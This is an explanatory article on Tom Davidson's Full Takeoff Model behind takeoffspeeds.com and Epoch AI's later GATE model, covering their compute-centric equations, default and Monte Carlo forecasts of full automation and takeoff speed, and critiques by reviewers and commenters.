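# The takeoffspeeds.com model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE model

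## 2020 to January 2023: the question and the model behind the website

Takeoffspeeds.com is an interactive website for forecasting how quickly artificial intelligence might go from doing a modest part of the world's mental work to doing all of it. The site runs the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI progress and economic growth. Tom Davidson designed the model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. Davidson released a draft report in January 2023 and summarised the work that June in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built the site. Epoch later made a second model of the same kind, *GATE* (2025).

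The site's main feature is the playground, a page where visitors enter their own assumptions and get graphs and summary tables, including a date for full automation and how long the run-up to it lasts. The site also has four ready-made analyses and a mathematical description of the model, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. One analysis summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn settings, and another ranks the settings by importance.

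### What "takeoff speed" means here

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used "takeoff" for the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Davidson applied the term to an earlier period, between AI that is already hugely useful and AI that can do everything, because he thought people disagreed more about it. If this period is short, there would be little time to notice danger and to study systems resembling the dangerous ones. A few actors would also be more likely to pull far ahead.

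Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It may be one system or many working together. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. Davidson weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging the workflows, and could finish that within a year if they made it a priority.

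AI could readily *automate* a task only if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing that task. Takeoff speed is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, whether or not anyone has actually automated them. Takeoff could therefore be over while most offices still looked much as before, so Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact.

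Davidson admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. He chose it over 5%, which a single success such as self-driving cars might account for, and over 50%, by which point the transformation would be well under way. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so 20% of the work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

### Bio Anchors and what Davidson added

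The starting point was a 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) it would have taken to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, based on comparisons with the brain and with evolution, and on trends in machine learning. The result was a wide probability distribution with a median near 1e35 FLOP, a 1 followed by 35 zeros. Cotra then projected when a training run of that size would become affordable, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

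Those projections were mostly steady trends. Chips and algorithms each doubled in efficiency every two or three years, and spending on the largest training run doubled every two and a half years until it reached 1% of American GDP. The projections included no contribution from AI to its own development.

Davidson kept Cotra's compute requirement but replaced the steady trends in chips and algorithms with progress that depends on the amount of research. In the model, AI that falls short of AGI also speeds up research and enlarges the economy that pays for the next training run. To model this, Davidson needed a second point on Cotra's scale, the compute for AI that can do only 20% of tasks. The distance from there to AGI is the FLOP gap, which Davidson measures in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

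The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to produce AGI with 2020 methods, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. It does not include data or training environments as separate inputs.

### Where the four orders of magnitude come from

Davidson sets the AGI training requirement at 1e36 FLOP, one order of magnitude (OOM) above Cotra's median, because AGI is harder than transformative AI. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 4 OOMs less than AGI, or 1e32 FLOP, but Davidson considers any gap from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

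The evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. In mid-2022 the largest publicly known training run had used about 3e24 FLOP. Davidson doubted that even 1e27 FLOP would be enough to train AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work, which caps the gap at 9 OOMs. Evidence from language models points to a gap of about 5 OOMs. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed from using them that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated language models' scores on a set of benchmarks, and in his extrapolation the first benchmark was solved with about 4 OOMs less compute than the last. Paid work varies more than benchmarks do, so the gap for work could be wider.

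Extrapolating from brain size gives a smaller estimate of the gap. In the full-length version, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson reads the literature as showing that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase amounts to 24 such steps, or about 110 points, which would take someone from being able to do very little paid work to being able to do nearly all of it. A model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. This is a very large extrapolation, and it treats ability as a single scale, even though a machine can be better than everyone at one task and useless at others, as a pocket calculator is. Davidson makes the same objection and raises the estimate to 2 or 3 OOMs because of it.

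If firms find it awkward to hand over only part of a job, large-scale automation will start shortly before AI can do the whole job, which would narrow the gap. The gap would be wider if some skills can be learned only from tasks that take weeks or months to show a result, since training for them could require more than 5 extra OOMs. Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs is an average of these clues, weighted by feel.

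### One step of the simulation

Each time step begins with a multiplication:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. If new methods get the same result from half the computation, software has doubled. Because the three terms multiply, their continuous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout, add.

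The total determines what share of tasks AI can perform. The share is 20% at 1e32 and 100% at 1e36, and Davidson fills in the values between them with what he calls a "pretty hacky method". The simulation then checks whether the world has enough computing power to run the AI at scale, which it nearly always does. The margin is wide at the default settings, where training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a working year, according to a reply under *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the post that announced the draft.

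According to the site's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A production function calculates output from inputs such as workers, machines and AI. More goods and services mean more money for chips, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and software research improves the algorithms. The simulation updates all three terms of the multiplication, then reallocates the world's labour, capital and computing power among the three activities before the next step.

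Davidson explains the feedback with a simplified version for software research:

research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. Research depends only on people when f is 0 and only on AI when f is 1. Suppose effective compute grows at 100% a year and human research effort at 25%. AI's contribution to growth is f × 100%, so it overtakes the human contribution once f passes 0.25. In hardware research, AI overtakes people at about the same share. For spending on chips, this happens later, at around 45%, because half of the economy's output in this version depends on physical capital that AI cannot replace.

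### How much automation is worth

The simplified version overstates the effect of AI because it assumes that enough AI can make up for any shortage of people. In the full model, the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much all the other tasks can contribute.

Say AI takes over a share x of all tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI merely keeps pace on its own tasks, output rises by that factor, and this is the minimum gain. If AI output on the automated tasks becomes unlimited, the gain reaches a ceiling:

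maximum gain = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The parameter ρ (rho) is always negative here and sets how much the unautomated tasks hold back the rest. At Davidson's default of −0.5, the exponent is 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

When half of all tasks are automated, people put twice as much labor into the other half, and output doubles. Unlimited AI can multiply output by at most another factor of four, for a total factor of eight.

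| Share of tasks automated | AI only keeps pace | Unlimited AI, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The values in the right-hand column depend heavily on ρ, for which Davidson had only loosely relevant evidence. At ρ = −1, the exponent drops to 2 and the maximum for 75% automation falls from 64 to 16.

The same arithmetic applies to research, where automating half of the tasks at least doubles a year's effort. In the full model, equipment also limits the gains, because it performs a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no new equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent limit is the computing power needed for experiments.

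### Wake-up and the returns to research

The acceleration comes from investment as well as automation. Davidson expects people to invest much more in AI once they realize how much it is worth, and calls that moment "wake-up". In the simulation, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year by the arithmetic above.

Before wake-up, human effort in software research grows at about 20% a year and in hardware research at about 4%. Afterwards the rates are 25% and 17%. World spending on computation grows at about 22% a year after wake-up, doubling roughly every three years. The share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run also climbs, at around 75% a year, until it hits a cap. (Davidson's summary also describes this as a tripling every year, which would be faster, but the toy calculation below fits the lower rate.)

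The precedents for these rates include American military research in the 1950s, munitions output in the Second World War, and the recent growth of the chip firms Nvidia and TSMC. Davidson describes the results as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", which is fair because nobody has seen the chip industry expand under that kind of demand.

Davidson estimates how much progress the extra research produces using the semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool from growth economics. In this model, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the result a fixed number of times, and that number is the return to research, r. For hardware, cumulative spending grew 5.4% a year between 2006 and 2022 while the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips grew 28% a year, so r is 28/5.4, or about 5.

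The data for software are much less reliable. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew at a rate of 52% a year. Tamay Besiroglu had estimated, by counting people who published machine-learning papers, that research input in computer vision grew by about 20%. That gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halves it to 1.25, following Cotra's reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a test with quick feedback than on a system nobody has built. In both fields, r shrinks as technology nears its physical limits.

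The halving matters because r = 1 is a threshold. Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is above 1, doubling the cumulative research more than doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Davidson calls the first outcome a software singularity and the second a software fizzle. His estimate of 1.25 is only slightly above 1, and the error in the data behind it could easily be larger than that gap.

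### The default run: 8 years, 12 years, 5 years

Davidson works up to the central estimate in stages.

The first is a toy calculation with no automation, as if companies used the new systems only for demonstrations. Effective compute in the largest run grows at about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then at about 0.4 once the run uses as large a share of the world's chips as it can. The rising share supplies 1 of the 4 OOMs. Better chips, better algorithms and wider chip production have to supply the other 3, which takes roughly 8 years at 0.4 a year. The average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year is cautious by the standards of the time. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, puts growth over the previous decade at about 1 OOM a year.

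With the same human investment, the full model gives 12 years instead of 8. Davidson attributes the difference to bottlenecks that the toy calculation omits, several of which are delays. Progress depends on cumulative research, which responds slowly to increased spending. If growth in yearly spending on hardware research rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. New chip designs need time to reach production, and then they join a large stock of older chips. Researchers also get in one another's way, so doubling their number less than doubles the year's progress.

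Then Davidson switches automation on, and the 12 years shrink to about 5. The speed-up is uneven. When AI can do 20% of research tasks, research effort rises by a factor of 1.25 to 2. At 75% the factor is at least 4 and could be far higher, so the last part of the gap goes by fastest. A larger economy also pays for larger training runs. (Drawing the settings at random, as in the 10,000 runs on the site, brings the median down to about 3 years.)

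In this default case, AI could readily automate all cognitive work in 2044. With the same compute requirement, Cotra's method gives 2050 for transformative AI, which is a lower bar than automating all cognitive work. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to early automation and about two to heavier spending, while other changes make the date somewhat later. A further option lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer on each problem, which makes the default date about five years earlier.

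If the requirement for AGI stays at 1e36 FLOP, a wider FLOP gap lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner. AI that can do 20% of the work becomes easier to build, so it arrives earlier and has longer to help with the research.

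## 2023 and 2024: what the playground showed, how people used it and what they disputed

The default run turns dozens of uncertain inputs into one date and one takeoff speed. The site also has 10,000 runs with randomly chosen inputs (a Monte Carlo analysis), which show the spread of possible results. Epoch AI also published a second set of runs that assumes AGI takes far less computation to train, and a comparison of the dates from several scenarios.

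### The 10,000 runs

Davidson gave the parameters a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, with "aggressive" meaning faster takeoff. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. The training requirement follows Cotra's distribution, moved up by one order of magnitude as in the default run. Davidson also cut from 10% to 4% the chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution used.

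The draws are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide FLOP gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson suspects he made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results, although no draw can fall outside the range he set for it.

Some combinations contradict what people already know. For example, a requirement of 1e30 FLOP with a gap of 6 OOMs would mean that 1e24 FLOP is enough for AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work, and companies had already trained models with more than that by 2022. The program therefore redraws everything except the training requirement until the run no longer implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3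 and the median takeoff from 5 years to about 4. Accounting for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens the takeoff by roughly one more year.

| | Median requirement about 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement about 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate all cognitive tasks: 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
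| Length of takeoff: 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

The takeoff figures count only runs that reach full automation by 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the runs with the higher requirement.

Takeoff is shorter when AGI is easier to train, for two reasons. The FLOP gap cannot be wider than the distance between today's largest training run and AGI. And if AGI takes little compute to train, the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so companies can cross much of the gap just by raising that share.

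Most of the acceleration comes just before full automation. In the median case, software efficiency is doubling every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, when it is one year away. By then world output is doubling every 0.7 years, which Davidson considers too fast because the model has no delays between developing AI and using it.

Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results by eye to get his own forecast. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, in case progress comes in a jump, and made takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for practical friction. The median stays at 3 years, but the 10th percentile falls to 0.3 years and the 90th rises to 20.

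### Which settings matter most

Davidson and Epoch ranked the parameters by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The AGI training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the FLOP gap. The parallelisation penalty, which determines how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time, came third, and the returns to software research came fourth. Smaller effects came from how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the unautomated tasks slow research down, and how far extra thinking time can replace training.

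An unnamed reviewer wrote that this method can mislead if one parameter's effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over the plausible values of all the others, and testing parameters in pairs. Davidson posted the reviewer's answers to a questionnaire as *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*.

### How people used the playground

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted his own settings in a comment under the announcement of the draft. He had earlier written a story about how the following five years might go, with a training requirement of 3e29 FLOP in mind, and he wanted to see whether the model would produce similar dates. Starting from the best-guess preset, he made three changes, of which he marked the last two as optional:

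| Parameter | Davidson's best guess | Kokotajlo's setting |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| FLOP gap | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs |

With these settings, AI automates 4% of the tasks in AI research and development in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and the singularity comes in mid-2028. These results were close enough to Kokotajlo's story that he tentatively adopted the numbers as part of it.

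He defended the higher software returns as closer to the evidence, since Davidson's figure was 2.5 before he halved it. The gap is smaller because the lower requirement leaves less room for a wide one. The agreement with his story is weak evidence for either, because the 3e29 figure came from the same beliefs as the story.

Kokotajlo also used the site to work out what other people's opinions implied. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, had given a 25% chance that AGI would need at most 6 extra orders of magnitude of compute, and a 65% chance that it would need at most 12. Kokotajlo guessed that Carlsmith's median was about 10, entered 3e33 FLOP and concluded that Carlsmith should expect a 50% chance of a singularity by 2033.

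The model reached a wider audience in June 2023, when Scott Alexander reviewed it in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander found that he could easily change the date of AGI in the playground but had trouble removing the explosion at the end, though an extreme parallelisation penalty or the "conservative" preset would do it. He thought the model's date for wake-up, around 2034, already looked much too late. He also suspected that forecasters with many parameters tend to adjust them until the answer matches what people around them expect, and the model's AGI date of 2043 matched very well. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match.

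In 2024, Liu and Writer (a screen name) presented the model in a video for the YouTube channel Rational Animations and sent viewers to the site to try it. Their script simplifies the model in two places. It applies the 2043 date to "all human labor", although the model covers only cognitive tasks. It also subtracts the median takeoff length from the median date to get 20% automation by 2040, but those medians come from separate distributions and may not occur in the same scenario.

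### The training requirement

Lowering the median training requirement by 5 orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years, but nobody can measure the requirement directly. The reviewer did not trust estimates based on the brain, and would not have been surprised if an artificial network could match the brain with 1% as many connections.

A commenter under the announcement guessed that the middle 70% of AI safety researchers would put the requirement between 1e29 and 1e33 FLOP, far below Davidson's 1e36. Others pointed out that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety, and Kokotajlo answered that the fear of sounding like a crank biases most people the other way. Davidson accepts that his figure is higher than some others, and ran the second Monte Carlo with a median of 1e31 for comparison. The two runs show how much the results depend on the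 requirement, but they give no reason to prefer one value over another.

### Why a narrower gap delays AGI

If the training requirement for AGI is held fixed, narrowing the FLOP gap makes takeoff faster but AGI later, because wake-up and AI that can help with the research both arrive later. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years this way delays AGI by about three years.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had discussed the argument with Davidson, accepted this as a result of the equations but doubted that it holds in the real world, because it requires everything else to stay the same when the gap changes. If companies find AI hard to fit into their work, the gap might widen, but the unautomated tasks might also hold research back more, and firms might refuse to pay for AI that thinks for a long time. When the critic entered these changes in the playground, using a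 gap of 7 OOMs, a ρ of −1.25 instead of −0.5 and no option to replace training with thinking time, takeoff became slower and AGI came later.

The critic also found a problem in the code. The model needs to know how much compute it takes to automate each share of tasks, including shares below 20%, and it calculates all of these from the AGI training requirement R and the seventh root of the gap, u:

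compute for 20% of tasks = R / u^7

compute for 5% of tasks = R / u^9.5

At the default settings, automating 5% of tasks takes about 4e30 FLOP. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder to automate than Davidson thought, but agrees with his estimate for the easier ones. They would raise R to 1e39 and the gap to 7 OOMs, which keeps the 20% threshold at 1e32. But these changes also increase u, so the 5% threshold drops to about 3e29, less than a tenth of its default value. Wake-up happens at 6%, so it comes about two and a half years earlier, even though they still agree with Davidson about the easier tasks.

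The critic rewrote this part of the code so that the lower thresholds depend only on the 20% threshold. After that, the same change left wake-up where it was, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that tasks close together in difficulty above 20% may also be close together below it. That is plausible in general, but it does not help when someone has learned something about only the hardest tasks. The code also sets the distance from 0% to 20% at half the FLOP gap, while Davidson wrote in the report that he expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the gap.

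The reviewer had a different objection, to the evidence for the size of the gap. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest. The range of human skill within one activity, such as Go, is little evidence of this, because AI can surpass every human player and still be unable to do most other jobs. Comparisons between activities are more relevant, and the reviewer read several of Davidson's estimates as minimums. If one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another that it is at least 4, then the gap is at least 4, and averaging the two gives too low a number. A larger gap would make takeoff slower than Davidson forecast.

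### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out training data and environments. Davidson suggests that a fuller model could let developers cross the gap with better data as well as more compute. More investment and AI labour would also help with data, but unlike chips and algorithms, the supply of good data was not already doubling every one to three years. Takeoff could be slower or faster depending on how quickly that supply can grow.

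The model also includes no delay between developing an AI system and using it. Davidson expects the delays to be short in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. For the rest of the economy, he partly allows for them by choosing a narrower FLOP gap. The reviewer doubted that this works. In a software singularity, each improvement has to arrive faster than the last, which cannot continue if every new system takes, say, three months to install. The delay would have to shrink towards zero, and the reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue explicitly that it would or to model the delays.

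In the simulation, people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks immediately. Davidson thinks this is reasonable for a programming assistant that does part of a job, but wrong for AI that replaces a whole occupation such as truck driving. He expects the error to matter less for AI research, where he does not expect AI to take over whole jobs all at once.

The model also leaves out sudden jumps in ability. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump near the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The reviewer thought such a jump much more likely, and would not have been shocked if a new method took AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer's example of a new method was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Measures of algorithmic efficiency, which count the computation needed to reach a fixed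 score, do not capture this kind of advance.

Even ordinary progress in algorithms may have a larger effect than it does in the model, because some new designs help larger systems more than smaller ones. The reviewer cited measurements of two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.18. Going from 1e24 FLOP to 1e36 would multiply that advantage by about 150, and three such advances would multiply it by several million. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the calculation extrapolates a trend measured on much smaller systems over 12 more OOMs.

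The reviewer also wanted the option to replace training with thinking time to be on by default, because developers would have every reason to use it. Epoch seems to have made this change later, since the best-guess preset began giving 2040 instead of 2044 and the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had to turn the option off.

Investment in the model follows preset growth rates, so no company weighs the cost of a training run against what it might earn. Davidson called this a significant weakness in a reply to a commenter. If AI companies capture only a little of the value they create, they may be unable to raise the money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after everyone has noticed what AI can do. He mentioned that Epoch was working on a model in which investors try to maximise their profits. GATE, which came out two years later, derives investment from a calculation of future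 benefits.

The same commenter doubted that economists have enough evidence for semi-endogenous growth models, on which the returns to research depend. Davidson answered that these models agree with a simple extrapolation of past progress as long as research effort keeps growing at its past rate. Extrapolation would go wrong if effort suddenly grew much faster, the situation he wanted to study. He knew of no better method, and used wide ranges for the returns in the Monte Carlo analysis.

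### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback between AI, investment and research, but gave five reasons why it might take longer to get going. With Davidson's encouragement, he published them as *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*.

One concern was that training data may get worse. AI-generated text is filling the web, and models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Lawsuits and publishers' refusals could also remove some of the best sources. Davidson agreed about the direction of these effects, but thought that synthetic data might be better than random internet text.

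Kannegieter also argued that more compute would not enable the existing kinds of model to reason about unfamiliar situations. As of November 2023, the best program solved 31% of the hidden puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of finding visual patterns from a few examples, compared with 84% for people. If he is right, Davidson's assumption that enough compute would have produced AGI with 2020 algorithms is wrong. Davidson replied that many of these failures become much less severe with scale, though full automation might need new algorithms, perhaps for memory. Test scores from 2023 could not resolve the dispute because the two disagreed about what larger models would do.

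On economic growth, Kannegieter pointed out that companies will replace workers with AI that does the job slightly worse if it costs less. Automation would then add less to output than the model predicts, leaving less money for research. Davidson conceded that his growth assumptions were "aggressive and unrealistic". But he thought slower growth would make little difference to the dates unless it also delayed wake-up, because the share of output that people invest in AI matters more than total output.

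The model applies a parallelisation penalty by raising each year's research effort to a power, 0.7 by default, before adding it to the total. Doubling a year's effort therefore produces about 1.6 times (2^0.7) as much progress. Kannegieter argued for a larger penalty because AI research is especially wasteful, with rival companies and countries duplicating each other's work and inexperienced investors funding poor projects. Lowering the power to 0.1 moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. One commenter found that the same change adds only two or three years with other settings.

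A power of 0.1 is extreme, since doubling the effort would give only 7% more progress. Kokotajlo objected that many other fields also have secretive competitors and ignorant investors, and that an assistant who makes each researcher twice as fast is different from a second researcher. Davidson added that a strong penalty would make the arrival of AGI more dramatic, because AI companies could avoid the penalty by running fewer copies at much higher speed.

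In his last argument, Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips for advanced AI, would set AI back by 20 months. He cited a survey from April 2023 in which scholars put the chance of an attack within a year at about 24% on average, though none occurred in that time. A commenter expected new American factories to reduce the danger after about five years. The model doesn't include wars, so a user can account for one only by adding a delay to the result.

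### A baseline to argue with

The reviewer wanted Davidson to test the model against history, for example by starting it in 2012 and checking its forecast for the next ten years. This would be a weak test, because Davidson had chosen some of the parameters to fit those years. The reviewer also asked for a list of surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The project resembled an attempt in 1750 to forecast the industrial revolution without knowing about electricity, and the reviewer expected reality to be quite different but still valued having a baseline to criticise.

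Kokotajlo had welcomed the model in similar terms in January 2023, predicting that later work would criticise it and build on it instead of starting from scratch. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Davidson had announced the draft, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff", apparently for the site's end-of-2024 review of posts from 2023.

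## 2025: GATE, Epoch AI's later model, and its reception

On 21 March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, with a technical paper, documentation and an interactive playground. As in the Full Takeoff Model, more compute lets AI do more tasks, which enlarges the economy and pays for more compute. Davidson mainly asked how quickly AI would improve, while GATE focuses more on how much the world would invest in AI and how fast the economy would grow as a result.

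GATE builds on the older model, but Epoch doesn't seem to have presented it as a replacement. In the *GATE* paper, Epoch credits Davidson with the FLOP gap and uses his estimate of the returns to hardware research and his method for estimating the limits of chip efficiency. The launch post for GATE doesn't mention takeoffspeeds.com, and Epoch's page about the older site has no notice that GATE replaced it.

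### From money to automated tasks

GATE has three modules. The first turns spending into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates what the economy produces with the people, AI and machines available.

In the compute module, money can go into chips, research on better chips or research on better algorithms. Better algorithms make every chip already installed more effective, while a better chip design improves only the chips that people buy afterwards. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year. Rapid expansion is expensive because factories and specialised suppliers take years to build up. At the default settings, expanding the stock by half in a year raises the price per chip to almost four times the normal level, and doubling the stock in a year raises it to ten times.

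The automation module uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale, equation 13 in the paper:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for inference (the computation used to run a trained model), and T is the AGI training requirement. The share f stays at f₀, 10% by default, when C is below the threshold C₀, and is 100% when C is above T. GATE covers every task in the economy, including physical work, whereas Davidson covered only cognitive tasks.

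The default for T is 1e36.5 FLOP. Epoch calls this a rough central estimate from Cotra, although Cotra's median was closer to 1e35. GATE also measures algorithmic progress from 2025 instead of 2020, which makes the same number of FLOP about one order of magnitude harder to reach at Epoch's assumed rate of progress.

Users set the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch puts at 5e25 FLOP. The default fraction is 0.55 in the appendix's table but 0.52 in the accompanying text. The distance is 10.8 OOMs, so 0.55 makes the gap about 6 OOMs and puts the threshold C₀ near 10^30.5 FLOP. Above the threshold, each additional OOM automates another 15% of all tasks. Davidson measured his gap of 4 OOMs from 20% automation, while GATE's gap starts at 10%. Measured from 20%, GATE's gap is about 5.3 OOMs.

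AI can also manage harder tasks by computing for longer on each one. GATE converts the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the size of the largest training run, ι (iota) is the factor by which inference increases, and m is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference that can replace one OOM of training. In the paper's example, m is 2, so a model trained with 1e30 FLOP and run with 100 times the inference counts as a model trained with 1e31 FLOP. By default, inference can increase by a factor of up to 100,000, which can replace 2.5 OOMs of training. A training run of 1e34 effective FLOP is therefore enough for full automation.

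If a task calls for ten times more training than the model had, running AI on it this way takes a hundred times more computation. The hardest tasks need a lot of computation in any case. GATE defines a "digital worker" as enough computation to replace one person on a task, which ranges from 1e15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 1e24 for the hardest. The computing power available for inference at the start of the simulation, 1e28 FLOP a year, could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

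The production module adds up human and digital workers on each task, then combines the tasks with the same type of formula that Davidson used. The default ρ is −0.65, so unautomated tasks hold back the rest slightly more than at Davidson's −0.5. If unlimited AI did half of all tasks and people moved to the other half, total labour input would rise almost sixfold. Output would only triple at first, because it also depends on buildings and machines.

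### How the planner chooses

GATE replaces Davidson's preset growth rates for investment with a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates the whole world's resources. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides computing power between training and inference. The planner aims to maximise the welfare of an average household over time. Welfare counts for 5% less with each year of delay, and extra consumption adds less to welfare when people are already rich.

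By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate every task. It therefore anticipates full automation and invests heavily before AI has earned much, whereas investment in Davidson's model speeds up only at wake-up.

The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so the program uses gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. It starts with a complete plan of 800 numbers, representing five free choices for each of 160 years. The program simulates the economy under this plan, calculates total welfare and works out how a small change in each number would affect it. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise welfare, and repeats these steps until the improvements become negligible or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Users see only the first 80 years, because a planner who knows the simulation is about to end has little reason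 to invest.

Gradient descent can get stuck on a plan that is better than any similar plan but worse than a very different one. As a check, the program also solves a version of the problem with fewer choices. If that version's plan gives higher welfare, the main solution must be wrong. In an early version of the documentation, Epoch AI also advised users who got an odd result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changed much.

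### The two designs compared

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides investment | Nobody; it follows preset growth rates that rise at wake-up | A social planner with perfect foresight by default |
| What drives research | Human researchers, equipment and AI, which takes over more research tasks as it improves | Money |
| Role of inference | Optional substitute for some of the training | Part of every run; the planner divides compute between inference and training |
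| Main results | Date of full automation and takeoff speed | Investment, output, consumption and automation over time |
| After full automation | AI does all the cognitive work in research, and efficiency keeps rising towards its limits | Training falls to zero, and Epoch warns that the results are likely to be poor |

In GATE, the main purpose of training is to automate more tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do everything that people can do. Epoch AI points out in the documentation that, in reality, further training could enable AI to do valuable work that no human can do.

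The treatment of research is a less obvious difference. The paper's equation for software is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−0.32) × I^0.14

S is software efficiency, I is yearly spending on software research, and θ (theta) is a constant that Epoch fits to the current growth rate. If spending grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows about 0.44 times as fast (0.14/0.32). Davidson's return to software research is 1.25, but that figure is per unit of research labour rather than spending. Epoch also starts from a return of 1.25 to labour, then multiplies it by 0.35 because higher spending pushes up the price of research, so that doubling the budget buys only about 27% more labour.

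The documentation contradicts the paper on this point. It lists 1.25 as the return to spending itself and leaves the exponent on spending at 0.14, which would change the other exponent from 0.32 to 0.11.

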